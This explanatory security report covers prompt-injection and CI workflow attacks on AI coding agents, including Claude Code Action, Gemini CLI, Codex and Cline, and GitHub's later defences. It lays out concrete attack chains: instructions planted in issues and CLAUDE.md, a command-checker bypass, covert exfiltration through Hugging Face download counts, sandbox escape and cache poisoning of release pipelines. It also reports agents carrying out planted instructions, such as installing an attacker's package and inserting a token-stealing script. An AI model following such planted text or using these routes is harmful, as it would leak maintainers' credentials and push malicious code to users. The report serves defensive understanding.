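An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the project uses a label as the trigger, the collaborator acts before the action looks up the time, and the comment can affect the task. Anthropic still scored the flaw at 7.5, close to the 7.8 for RyotaK's findings, which could have let a stranger take over a repository.

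It isn't clear whether Anthropic has fixed this. Jha reported it on August 5 and Anthropic confirmed it on August 13, but no fixed version had been confirmed by August 24. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, a second CodeAnt article, gives the same status. It cites pull request 1592, which concerns how the action derives trigger times, but Sood doesn't say whether this introduced the faulty lookup or was meant to correct it. No fix seems to have been publicly confirmed since.

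Requiring the two events to come from the same person blocked the attack in Jha's test. Jha recommends a stricter check that ties the run to the exact event that started it, because a person can add the same label twice. Until a fix is confirmed, maintainers can use a different trigger or give the triage role only to people they would trust to influence Claude's work. They should also review anything a label-triggered run produces before another workflow builds or deploys it.

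### What the documentation promises and warns against

As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation describes two checks that run in both modes before Claude starts. On issue and pull request events, the person who triggers the action must have write access. On every event, the action rejects bots unless the maintainer has listed them in `allowed_bots`.

Allowing all bots can bring back RyotaK's bypass. *Security* warns that the action doesn't check allowed bots' permissions or whether they are installed on the repository. If a public project allows all bots and its workflow responds to issues or comments, any stranger's app can start Claude with any text the stranger chooses. The page advises maintainers to name each bot they allow.

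The documentation also limits what maintainers should expect from the other protections:

- The action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and some other hidden text before Claude reads it, but *Security* expects people to find new ways to hide text. It recommends reading the raw version of outsiders' contributions first.
- Claude doesn't open pull requests by default when someone mentions it. It pushes a branch and posts a link, so a person decides whether to propose the change. A thief who has the app's token can ignore this.
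- Workflows on `pull_request_target` should not download a contributor's branch into the main working folder before the action runs. If Claude needs those files, they belong in a subfolder.
- The full record of Claude's work stays out of the log unless a maintainer turns it on, but GitHub's debug mode turns it on too. On a public project, anyone can read that log.

Anthropic also provides a simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which, unlike Claude Code Action, doesn't check who started it or restore the project's settings.

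Anthropic still offers an option that lets people without write access start the action, but its security page marks the option "RISKY". The option works only if the maintainer supplies a token for the job, which Claude uses instead of the more powerful app token. Anthropic recommends using the job's GITHUB_TOKEN with very few permissions, because an attacker could recover a longer-lasting token piece by piece over many runs. It describes the removal of credentials as a best-effort measure that reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

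According to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.227*, from August 2026, every shell command had been failing when a workflow used this option on GitHub's own runners. The notes don't give the cause. A maintainer who blamed the sandbox could have turned the protection off with a single setting.

The page also recommends a short list of permitted tools, and its example in June 2026 allowed GitHub's command for viewing issues. RyotaK had used that command to show how data could leak through a web address, and the example didn't include the filter Anthropic had built for its own workflows. The Hacker News advises giving these workflows no secrets beyond the Anthropic key and the GITHUB_TOKEN. RyotaK, who reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, advises against using the option at all.

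## Flaws in Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code shown in August 2026

Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, got past the protections of Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He tested Claude Code in the workflows of Anthropic's own repository and ran similar tests on the other two. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026, in a talk listed as "Trusted Enough to Run".

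By the time of the talk, the vendors had patched all the flaws. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes their shared pattern. One part of a product classifies something as safe, and a later part relies on that check to do something riskier than the check covered. For example, a website may be safe for an agent to read but unsafe for it to send arbitrary requests to.

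Meged used the vendors' default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame the results on a customer's mistake. Anthropic had given roughly that answer about Claude Code Security Review when it told maintainers to keep untrusted pull requests away from the action.

### Which attacks needed a pull request

eSecurity Planet reports that Meged's attacks on the vendors' repositories all began with an issue. The account that opened it needed no privileges in the repository, according to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026). The same agents also review pull requests, which an attacker could use to exploit one of the Gemini CLI flaws. That flaw depends on a settings file, which an issue can't deliver by itself because it contains only text.

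The last row of the table is a separate finding from November 2026 by two researchers at Depi, another security company.

| Flaw | Starts with | Where it applied | What an attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command checker | Issue | Anthropic's own repository | Code running on the runner, and its credentials |
| Claude Code's approval of a whole website | Issue | Anthropic's own repository | A hidden way to send data out |
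| Gemini CLI's trust in settings files | Pull request | Workflows that review outsiders' code | Code running on the runner before the sandbox started |
| Gemini CLI's removal of credentials | Issue | Google's own repository | The runner's credentials |
| Codex's shared instruction file | Issue | OpenAI's own repository | Control of the next agent run |
| Codex's issue-labelling workflow | Issue | OpenAI's own repository | By Depi's account, control over what OpenAI would publish |

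All of these were researchers' demonstrations. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed two of the flaws in June 2026, one in Gemini CLI and one in Claude Code, and recorded no exploitation of either.

### A checker that misread a command

Claude Code examines a shell command before running it. According to Witts, it had 23 checks against command injection, in which an attacker slips a harmful command into one that looks harmless. Meged got a command past all 23 because the checker and Git, the program that records a project's history, interpreted part of it differently.

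The checker treated the value of one Git option as ordinary text, but Git uses that value as the location of a program to start, and it ran the program it found there.

Hidden instructions in an issue led Claude to run the command. The attacker's code could then read files on the runner and steal the GitHub and Anthropic credentials. SC Media reports that an attacker could also have changed the repository.

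A checker like this has to account for how every permitted program interprets its options. Qodo's denylist had failed for a similar reason, since it checked comments before Dynaconf expanded them. Anthropic could have added a check for the option Meged used, but an attacker could look for another one that the checker handled incorrectly.

Anthropic instead removed Claude's access to the shell. Meged then got secrets out through commands for reading files, which Claude Code approved automatically. RyotaK had also used such commands. After Anthropic fixed that too, Meged found a third way to get data out, using a tool that reads web pages.

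### Download counts on an approved website

The tool, WebFetch, needed no further permission to read websites that Anthropic had approved in advance. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, including any repository an attacker might create there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, adds that a maintainer's list of permitted tools didn't restrict these requests.

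Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and shows the counts publicly. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of the flaw, a misled Claude could encode data in its requests for files in the attacker's repositories. The attacker could then work out the data from the counts, without Claude posting anything on the site. The data could be a file, the output of a command or the runner's environment variables.

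This is presumably slower than posting a key in a comment, but keys are short. It leaves nothing in the project's issues or pull requests for a maintainer to notice.

Anthropic fixed this flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163 and published its advisory on June 17, 2026. The flaw dated back to version 0.2.54, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. So version 2.1.128, which fixed the Read tool problem that Microsoft found, was still vulnerable.

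OSV lists the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10, and CISA judged that its impact was partial and that attackers couldn't easily automate it. Those ratings seem fair for a flaw that only helps someone who has already misled Claude. But this CVE covers only the Hugging Face channel, so its ratings understate the seriousness of Meged's findings as a whole. The command checker's flaw was worse because it let an attacker run code.

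If Claude had been better at resisting planted instructions, all three attacks would have been harder to start, but the checker would still have misread the command and WebFetch would still have accepted any Hugging Face address. Fixing those two flaws protects the project even when Claude follows planted instructions, at least against these methods.

### Settings that took effect before the sandbox started

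An attacker could exploit the Gemini CLI settings flaw without misleading a model. Novee described the flaw in April 2026, about a week after Google published an advisory, and it later received the identifier CVE-2026-12537. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Meged and Devansh Batham with reporting it.

Gemini CLI looks for settings in a folder named `.gemini` inside the project it is working on. One of the files there can set environment variables. When a person starts Gemini CLI interactively, they must choose to trust the project's folder before the program loads these settings. In a workflow, nobody is present to make that choice, and older versions trusted the folder automatically in this "headless" mode.

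That was dangerous if the folder held a stranger's code. Google's advisory gives workflows that review outsiders' pull requests as an example, according to the copy in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*. In such a workflow, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request that includes a settings file.
2. The workflow downloads the contributor's branch and starts Gemini CLI in that folder.
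3. Gemini CLI trusts the folder and loads the environment variables from the attacker's file.
4. It prepares a command to start its sandbox. Text from the attacker's file ends up in that command and runs directly on the runner.
5. The sandbox can't contain the attacker's program, which is already running outside it.

*CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, places the fault in the part of Gemini CLI that launches the sandbox's container. That part didn't sanitize text before using it in a command. SecurityWeek quotes Novee as saying that an outsider could reach any secrets, credentials and source code available to the workflow.

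The attacker's program ran before the Gemini model reviewed the code, so the model couldn't have stopped the attack even by ignoring every planted instruction. CodeRabbit's model also couldn't stop Amiet's attack through RuboCop's configuration file.

Google scored the flaw at 10.0, the maximum, under version 4 of the CVSS scale. INCIBE lists it at 7.8 under version 3, so comparisons with other flaws are only meaningful between scores from the same version. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected system.

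### What Google's fix asks of maintainers

Google released fixes in Gemini CLI 0.39.1, the preview release 0.40.0-preview.3, and version 0.1.22 of `run-gemini-cli`, the GitHub Action that runs Gemini CLI. Headless mode now follows the same rule as interactive mode, so Gemini CLI loads a folder's settings only after someone has explicitly trusted the folder.

This change broke legitimate workflows that had relied on automatic trust. They stopped loading their own settings, and their maintainers had to update them. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google said that anyone using headless mode without folder trust would need to review their setup manually.

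A maintainer can undo the protection during that review by marking a folder that contains a contributor's branch as trusted. This is the easiest way to restore the workflow's settings, but it also trusts the contributor's settings. Google's guidance for the action is therefore as important as the new version, and the CVE record directs users to both.

Anthropic's fix for the similar flaw that Tenable found restores Claude's settings from the base branch, so maintainers don't have to judge whether the folder is safe. That makes it a better default than Google's rule for reviewing pull requests. Google's rule is broader because it also covers folders that don't come from a pull request.

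The Gemini CLI flaw had no CVE when The Hacker News reported it in April, and INCIBE lists its entry as published on June 24. A scanner that searched only for CVEs would have missed the flaw for about two months, even though it had the highest possible severity score.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported in September on eight related flaws that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched then. Git doesn't normally copy these settings when someone downloads a branch, so an ordinary pull request usually can't deliver them. The risk is greater when someone receives a whole repository folder, for example in an archive, and opens it with an agent.

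### The allowlist that Gemini CLI ignored

Google's April advisory also covers a flaw in how Gemini CLI applied its list of permitted commands. In its automatic mode, called "yolo", where the agent doesn't ask for approval, Gemini CLI ignored any detailed restrictions in the list. Even if a maintainer had permitted only a command that prints text, Gemini could run any command. The update made Gemini CLI apply the restrictions in automatic mode too.

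Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers exploited this flaw from a public issue and combined it with a leaked OIDC credentials file to obtain the Editor role on a Google Cloud project. That role lets its holder change most of the project's resources. HackRead's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that the flaw put Google's own `gemini-cli` repository, which had more than 101,000 stars, at risk of a complete takeover. Pillar says an attacker could then have attacked the people who install Gemini CLI.

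Meged's attack on Google's repository also began with an issue, but according to Witts it exploited a different weakness. Google had removed the credentials from the environment of the commands that Gemini started, but a command could still read the main program's copy through `/proc`. Fendley and colleagues had already used nearly the same weakness against Google's action.

Witts links Google's score of 10.0 to this attack. The advisory's title, as reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, mentions only folder trust and the allowlist, so it is unclear whether Google meant the score to also cover the `/proc` weakness.

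Maintainers set an allowlist partly because they expect someone to mislead the model eventually. A more resistant model would be misled less often, but it can't make up for a program that ignores the allowlist.

### Instructions that one Codex run left for the next

Many projects keep a file named `AGENTS.md` that tells coding agents how the project works, for example how to run its tests. Codex loads it automatically and treats it as guidance from the project. Claude Code has an equivalent, `CLAUDE.md`, which an attacker tried to use against a live repository in 2026. Unlike Gemini CLI's settings file, `AGENTS.md` affects only the model, and no program has to execute anything in it.

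A workflow in OpenAI's repository ran Codex twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. Meged's issue made the first run write instructions into `AGENTS.md`. The second run then loaded the file and treated those instructions as the project's own.

According to Security Arsenal, this gave Meged control of the next agent run. His attacks at Anthropic and Google went further and ran code on the runners. The damage an attacker could do by controlling the next run would depend on its tools and credentials.

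Codex's sandbox worked as intended. A coding agent usually has to change files in its working folder, which contains `AGENTS.md`, so the sandbox let the first run write to it. The fault was in a workflow that let a more privileged run start in a folder that a stranger had influenced. OpenAI's response fits this explanation, since the company changed its workflow and documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input.

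OpenAI split the two runs into separate jobs. On GitHub's own machines, the second job starts on a new runner, without any files that the first one changed. It can download a clean copy of the project, including the version of `AGENTS.md` that the maintainers approved. The first job can pass on a result only if the workflow explicitly transfers it.

This works only if the jobs are truly separate. A machine the project maintains itself may keep files from one job to the next, and a workflow that transfers the whole folder would bring the problem back. The first job's result also remains untrusted, because a stranger's text may have influenced it. OpenAI's change protects only its own repository. According to eSecurity Planet, the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

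Better resistance to planted text could have stopped this attack during the first run, when Codex read the issue. It would have helped much less in the second run, because Codex is supposed to follow `AGENTS.md`. If Codex ignored the file, it would miss useful guidance in every project that has one. Whether a maintainer or an earlier run wrote the file can't be determined from its contents alone, so the workflow has to control where the file comes from.

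### From an issue label towards a Codex release

Separate jobs can still affect each other through a cache. GitHub lets workflows save files, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. A job that restores a cache may use whatever an earlier job put there.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack chain that included a cache. Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse of Depi, known online as Worty and Madder, published it on November 11, three months after Meged's talk.

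The attack started in the workflow that suggests labels for new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. Wang and colleagues had looked at the script that applied those labels, but Worty and Madder attacked the job that ran Codex. In outline, their attack had four steps:

1. An issue with planted instructions gave them code execution inside Codex's sandbox.
2. They escaped the sandbox through a debugging channel that another program had left open in the runner's folder for temporary files.
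3. They used the channel to read secrets from that program's memory.
4. They used cache poisoning, which means replacing saved files with altered ones, to move towards the process that publishes Codex on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages.

Developers download the Codex package millions of times a month. If a release job had used altered files from the cache, OpenAI could have published the attacker's code as a normal update.

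Worty and Madder say they gained control of the publishing pipeline for the real package, not a test environment. They say a real attacker could have produced a malicious release, but they don't claim to have published one. The article's summary describes the attack as leading "toward" a backdoor in the package. The evidence therefore suggests that the researchers' demonstration reached OpenAI's release process, by Depi's account, but stopped before it affected users.

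Depi also has a commercial interest in the result, because its product had flagged the workflow. Some of its customers had assumed the warning was a false alarm. OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish, which suggests it had closed the route by then.

A more resistant model might have stopped the attack at the first step. But any other code running in the sandbox could still have used the debugging channel, and the job that labels issues would still have shared a cache with the job that publishes software. A project can prevent that sharing by building its releases without any cache that less trusted jobs can change.

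## Attacks on live repositories in 2026

The cases described so far, except for the attack on elementary-data, were researchers' demonstrations. In early 2026, attackers also targeted well-known live projects. They broke into several through ordinary workflow faults and into one, the coding tool Cline, apparently by misleading an AI agent. In the best-documented attempt on a live project's AI reviewer, the model refused to comply.

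### The hackerbot-claw campaign

An account called hackerbot-claw appeared on GitHub on February 20, 2026. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. On March 1, the Open Source Security Foundation advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) rated the campaign's severity as high.

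The monitoring company Datadog was one of the targets. According to its report, *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments across nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for the workflow security company StepSecurity, covers seven of the repositories. The table adds an eighth from Datadog's report.

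| Repository | What carried the attack | Did the attacker's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| `avelino/awesome-go` | A program that checks the quality of contributions | Yes, and it sent out a token that could change files |
| `project-akri/akri` | A script that updates version numbers | Yes |
| `aquasecurity/trivy` | A setup step loaded from the pull request | Yes, and the attacker took over the repository |
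| `DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner` | A file name | Yes, on the second attempt |
| `microsoft/ai-discovery-agent` | A branch name | Probably |
| `RustPython/RustPython` | A branch name | Only a fragment |
| `ambient-code/platform` | An instruction file for an AI reviewer | No |
| `DataDog/datadog-agent` | Two issues addressed to an AI agent | No |

The first six attacks didn't need a language model on the project's side. In the first three, the workflow ran a file that the attacker had changed. In the next three, it pasted a name containing a command into a shell script. An attacker exploited the same fault at elementary-data through a comment.

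Sharma counts four, five and six successful attacks in different parts of the article. The evidence is good for four. At RustPython, the runner began running the attacker's command, but an encoding error stopped it before it downloaded anything. At Microsoft's repository, a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, which suggests that the command ran. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security, Cohen (2026) treats that case as unconfirmed.

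The attacker could have done a lot of damage with the token stolen from awesome-go, because that list of Go software has more than 140,000 stars. Cohen couldn't establish whether the attacker used the token before it expired.

Cohen also doubts that the account was as autonomous as its profile suggested. Some steps were too fast for a person, such as uploading the first change 11 seconds after copying a repository. But someone repeatedly started the account's own workflows by hand, and the account updated its public profile less often after the theft at Trivy. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and strategy, while a model wrote and submitted the attacks.

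### A poisoned `CLAUDE.md`

The open-source project ambient-code/platform used Claude Code Action to review pull requests. On February 28, hackerbot-claw opened one that replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md`, the file that tells Claude how to work on the project. The attacker removed 109 lines of real documentation and wrote instructions in a friendly tone. They told Claude to:

- add a hidden note to the project's README saying that the injection had succeeded
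- commit the change and push it to the repository
- post a comment saying that the pull request was approved and ready to merge

The workflow's configuration made the attack much easier. It ran on `pull_request_target`, which gave it access to the project's secrets, and it downloaded the contributor's branch. It then prompted Claude to read the attacker's version of `CLAUDE.md` as the "master project instructions". The maintainers had also let anyone start the action. The action logged a warning that it was skipping its check for write access, but the job continued.

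The job held a credential for Claude and a GitHub token with write access to `contents`. Code review doesn't require that write access, and anyone who obtained the token could have changed the project's files.

The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't follow the instructions. It posted a review that opened with a security warning and advised against merging. About 12 minutes later, the attacker opened a second pull request that presented the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused those too. In its reasoning, which remained in the job's summary, it identified the loaded file as a malicious version from the pull request. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The workflow has since been switched off.

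If Claude had complied, the damage would probably have been small. The workflow's allowlist let Claude view pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not edit files or push commits, so the first two instructions would have failed even though the token had write access. Claude could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a hurried maintainer to merge the pull request. Every later Claude session in the project would then have loaded the attacker's file, as Claude pointed out in its review.

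A more ambitious attacker could have asked Claude for credentials. Until May, Anthropic hadn't fixed the Read tool problem that Microsoft found, so a misled Claude might have posted a key in its review, and possibly the write token.

Sharma blames the workflow's configuration and says Anthropic's official examples used none of these risky settings. That is mostly right, but RyotaK found that Anthropic's example for sorting issues let anyone start the action.

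### Trivy, where no model stood in the way

About two hours before the first attempt at ambient-code, the same account broke into Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. The workflow it attacked also ran on `pull_request_target` and downloaded the contributor's branch, but didn't use a model.

The workflow loaded one of its setup steps from the downloaded pull request branch, despite a note in the workflow file that it never executed code from the pull request. The attacker changed that step, and the runner executed it with the job's secrets. These included a personal access token, a long-lived credential that worked across Aqua's organisation and could do far more than the job's temporary token.

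Nineteen minutes after the workflow started, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly to Trivy's repository. The attacker then made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one and deleted releases 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. According to Cohen, the token also gave access to credentials for publishing code editor extensions. The attacker used one of those credentials to release a malicious Trivy extension on Open VSX, a public marketplace.

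The attack used AI agents only at this stage, on the computers of people who installed the extension. The extension tried to start five coding agents, including Claude and Codex, with their permission checks turned off, then told them to collect and send out credentials. One version was supposed to publish what it found in a new repository under the victim's account, but Cohen found no such public repositories, so it is unclear whether the extension had any victims.

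Aqua removed the workflow and the extension, revoked the publishing token and restored the repository. People who had installed Trivy from container images or package managers were apparently unaffected.

The attacker's file at ambient-code could take effect only if Claude followed it, whereas Trivy's runner executed the attacker's file as a normal part of the job. If ambient-code's workflow had also run the contributor's tests, Claude's refusal wouldn't have protected the token.

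### Datadog's warning came after the command

Datadog's own AI reviewer, BewAIre, looks for malicious changes in pull requests. On February 27, it raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request in the datadog-iac-scanner repository. By then, the workflow had tried and failed to run the command in the file name.

The attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked. Within about two minutes, the attacker had pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. BewAIre flagged the second pull request as well, but it only alerted the security team and was not connected to the workflow. CodeRabbit's model had also given an accurate warning while Amiet's program was running on the company's server, but the warning did not stop it.

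The job's token could write to `contents` and `pull-requests`, the same permissions the attacker obtained at awesome-go. Datadog's organisation-wide rules limited what the attacker could do with the token. They require a pull request for any change to a main branch, restrict changes to release tags and prevent workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The job also held no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

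Hamsen and colleagues say that the attacker successfully exploited a workflow and that these controls contained the damage. Their description is more accurate than that in Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up*, which says that the controls prevented the attack from succeeding.

Later that morning, the account opened two issues in the datadog-agent repository, where a workflow used Claude Code Action to assign new issues to teams. In the first, the attacker told Claude to label every open issue and write a short story about hackerbot-claw, and in the second, to edit the file that determines who must review changes. Both issues mentioned specific defences in the workflow's prompt, so the attacker had evidently studied it.

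Claude identified both issues as manipulation and continued sorting them. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful injection wouldn't have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker add code to the repository.

### How an issue title led to an unauthorised release of Cline

The clearest case of real harm from planted text involved an agent that sorted issues rather than reviewing code. Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title into the prompt and let Claude run shell commands.

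Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, explains in *Clinejection* how a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like a tool's error message and tells Claude to install a helper package.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's script on the runner.
3. The script fills the repository's cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the script saves altered files under the names that the nightly release job expects.
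4. That night, the release job restores the altered files. They run and steal the tokens for publishing Cline on npm and two extension marketplaces.

Cline's developers had limited the triage job's GitHub token to reading the code and writing to issues, but the job shared a cache with the nightly job, which held much stronger credentials. The nightly job's tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases. Worty and Madder later used the same method against Codex.

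Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach Cline, without success. He had tested the attack on a public copy of the repository, where others could see his planted text. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from archived GitHub records. On January 28, an account named glthub-actions, spelled with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", opened an issue on the live project with a title much like Khan's. A few minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

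Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan associated with his own cache-poisoning tool. The evidence for this part of the chain is circumstantial, and Khan wrote at the time that he couldn't be sure how the intruder had got in. Bargury's reconstruction is still probably right, because Claude had installed the package in all of Khan's tests on the copy and the dates fit.

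Khan published his findings on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that its developers deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. The page they used to check showed no active tokens. On February 10, an anonymous person wrote to Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

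On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Its only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory. StepSecurity reported that a user account had published the version by hand, without the signed record of origin that normal releases include. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected, according to The Hacker News (2026).

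LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads during those eight hours. Despite the headline, this isn't a count of affected computers, because one machine can download a package several times, and automated builds often do.

Cline calls the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point. Even so, the update installed an agent with broad access to users' computers without their consent, and the intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole their passwords.

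### Attempts that Microsoft saw, and the larger campaigns

Microsoft also found that an AI bot had carried out planted instructions in a fork of a major open-source documentation project. The bot handled new issues and could search and read files and open pull requests. An issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry contained exact steps for the bot to follow. The bot found the right page, added an invisible image tag containing a script and proposed the change in a pull request.

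If someone had merged the change and published the site, the script would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which instructions worked before trying them elsewhere. The bot did follow the instructions, but the case is better evidence of preparation than of a successful attack on the documentation project.

Attacks on AI agents are still rare next to attacks on ordinary automation. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden-text attacks on AI agents. Radware, a security company, found 83 posts to 61 repositories aimed at ordinary workflows. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The attackers were trying to spread a program that steals CI secrets, according to Aikido's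 *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*.

### How much a refusal proves

Branch rules protected Datadog's main branch in the hackerbot-claw campaign, and ambient-code's allowlist would have blocked two of the three planted instructions. Sharma gives both too little credit by calling Claude's detection of the poisoned file the only defence that held.

The refusal does show that a model can resist instructions in a live workflow, even when they come in a file that the workflow has told it to trust. Claude refused four attempts in two days, including the two issues at Datadog, but four attempts are too few to show that it resists reliably. If such an attack worked one time in ten, four independent attempts would all fail about two-thirds of the time. These four were also written by one attacker, so they weren't independent.

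They were also crude. The attacker asked for conspicuous vandalism and, in the issues at Datadog, openly told Claude to ignore its previous instructions. The attack on Cline used an issue title that requested a single plausible step, installing a missing tool. Khan tested that approach on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than the one at ambient-code, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the wording.

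Anthropic's own measurements are more informative because they cover repeated attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 tries had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, ten tries gave a 58.4% chance. Newer models may do better, but projects don't always use the newest or most expensive model to sort issues and review code.

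An attacker on GitHub can't always make 100 attempts unnoticed. At ambient-code, Claude publicly warned the maintainers who was attacking them and how, which gave them a chance to block the account or turn off the workflow. Such warnings help only if someone reads them in time. At awesome-go, hackerbot-claw made six attempts over 18 hours and took the token on the last one.

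## How permissions and workflows were tightened

The vulnerable workflows at Trivy and ambient-code ran on `pull_request_target`, which gave them access to their project's secrets, and then downloaded the contributor's branch. The maintainers wrote those workflows, but GitHub determines how easy that mistake is to make. Starting in December 2025, GitHub restricted several features that attackers had relied on. It also released a framework for running AI agents in workflows that gives the agent read-only access and uses a separate job to make changes.

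### Old workflow files and strangers' code

Before December 8, 2025, a `pull_request_target` job could take its workflow file from whichever branch the pull request targeted. Maintainers who fixed a vulnerable workflow on the main branch sometimes left an old copy on another branch, and an attacker could run that copy by opening a pull request against that branch. GitHub says attackers exploited outdated workflows this way. The file now always comes from the default branch, so maintainers need to fix it only there.

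The same update closed a gap in environments, which are named groups of secrets that a job receives only if it meets certain conditions. One common condition is the branch name. For pull requests, GitHub used to check the name of the contributor's branch, which the contributor chooses. It now checks the branch or trial merge that the job runs from.

On June 18, 2026, GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for downloading code to a runner. This version blocks fetching a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` job. It does the same in a `workflow_run` job, which starts after another workflow, if a pull request started that earlier workflow. By the end of July, projects that followed a moving label such as `v4` had received the same protection, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*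 (2026). Projects that had pinned an exact version had to update it themselves.

A maintainer can turn off the refusal with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that people would notice it in a review. The refusal also doesn't apply if a script downloads the branch with Git directly, or if another event, such as `issue_comment`, started the job. The new version of `actions/checkout` therefore doesn't stop a review bot's workflow from downloading a stranger's branch when a typed command starts the bot.

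GitHub's next step was to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. It first planned to start on November 2, 2026, then moved the date to December 2. It scheduled two-hour rehearsals for November 9 and 16, during which affected workflows would fail so that maintainers could find them before the block began. GitHub says that projects that depend on the event can allow it for particular workflow files, and that the rule doesn't affect private repositories.

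A maintainer who wants a bot to review strangers' contributions may well make that exception. The job then gets the same secrets as before, and the pull request's title still goes into the prompt. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review needed only these two things from the event. The block also doesn't cover `issue_comment` and `issues`, the events that attackers used at elementary-data and Cline.

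### Rules on who can start a workflow

GitHub enforces the block through a broader feature, workflow execution protections, which entered public preview on June 18, 2026. Administrators list the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, and the events that may trigger them. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, they can set these rules for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub checks the rules before a run begins, so an error in one workflow file can't override them. Administrators can also test a rule in "evaluate mode", which records the runs the rule would have blocked but lets them proceed.

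GitHub (2026) suggests letting only maintainers start workflows manually. In Amiet's laos demonstration, his server used the bot's token to start the publishing workflow, and this restriction would probably have blocked that step. An attacker could still have changed the build script and waited for a maintainer to start the workflow.

An organisation could also require write access from anyone who starts its review bot. Claude Code Action makes this check in its own code, and RyotaK bypassed it by registering an app. A rule enforced by GitHub wouldn't depend on every vendor writing the check correctly. But it would control only who starts the run, and the bot might still read text from anyone.

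On July 28, 2026, GitHub began holding some workflow runs for approval, even in projects that had set no rules. The change is meant to stop attackers who use stolen credentials to push a malicious workflow file. According to GitHub (2026), a collaborator with write access must approve the held run while logged in through a browser, so a stolen access token shouldn't be enough. TechRepublic points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it recognises suspicious runs. Maintainers therefore can't tell how many it misses.

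### Caches, actions and network connections

The attack on Cline depended on a cache that an issue-sorting job shared with the nightly release job. Until June 2026, GitHub let every workflow write to such a cache, including workflows that strangers could start. Those workflows now have read-only access to the default branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). An attacker who took over a job like Cline's issue-sorting job could therefore no longer fill the cache with junk or save altered files for the release job to restore.

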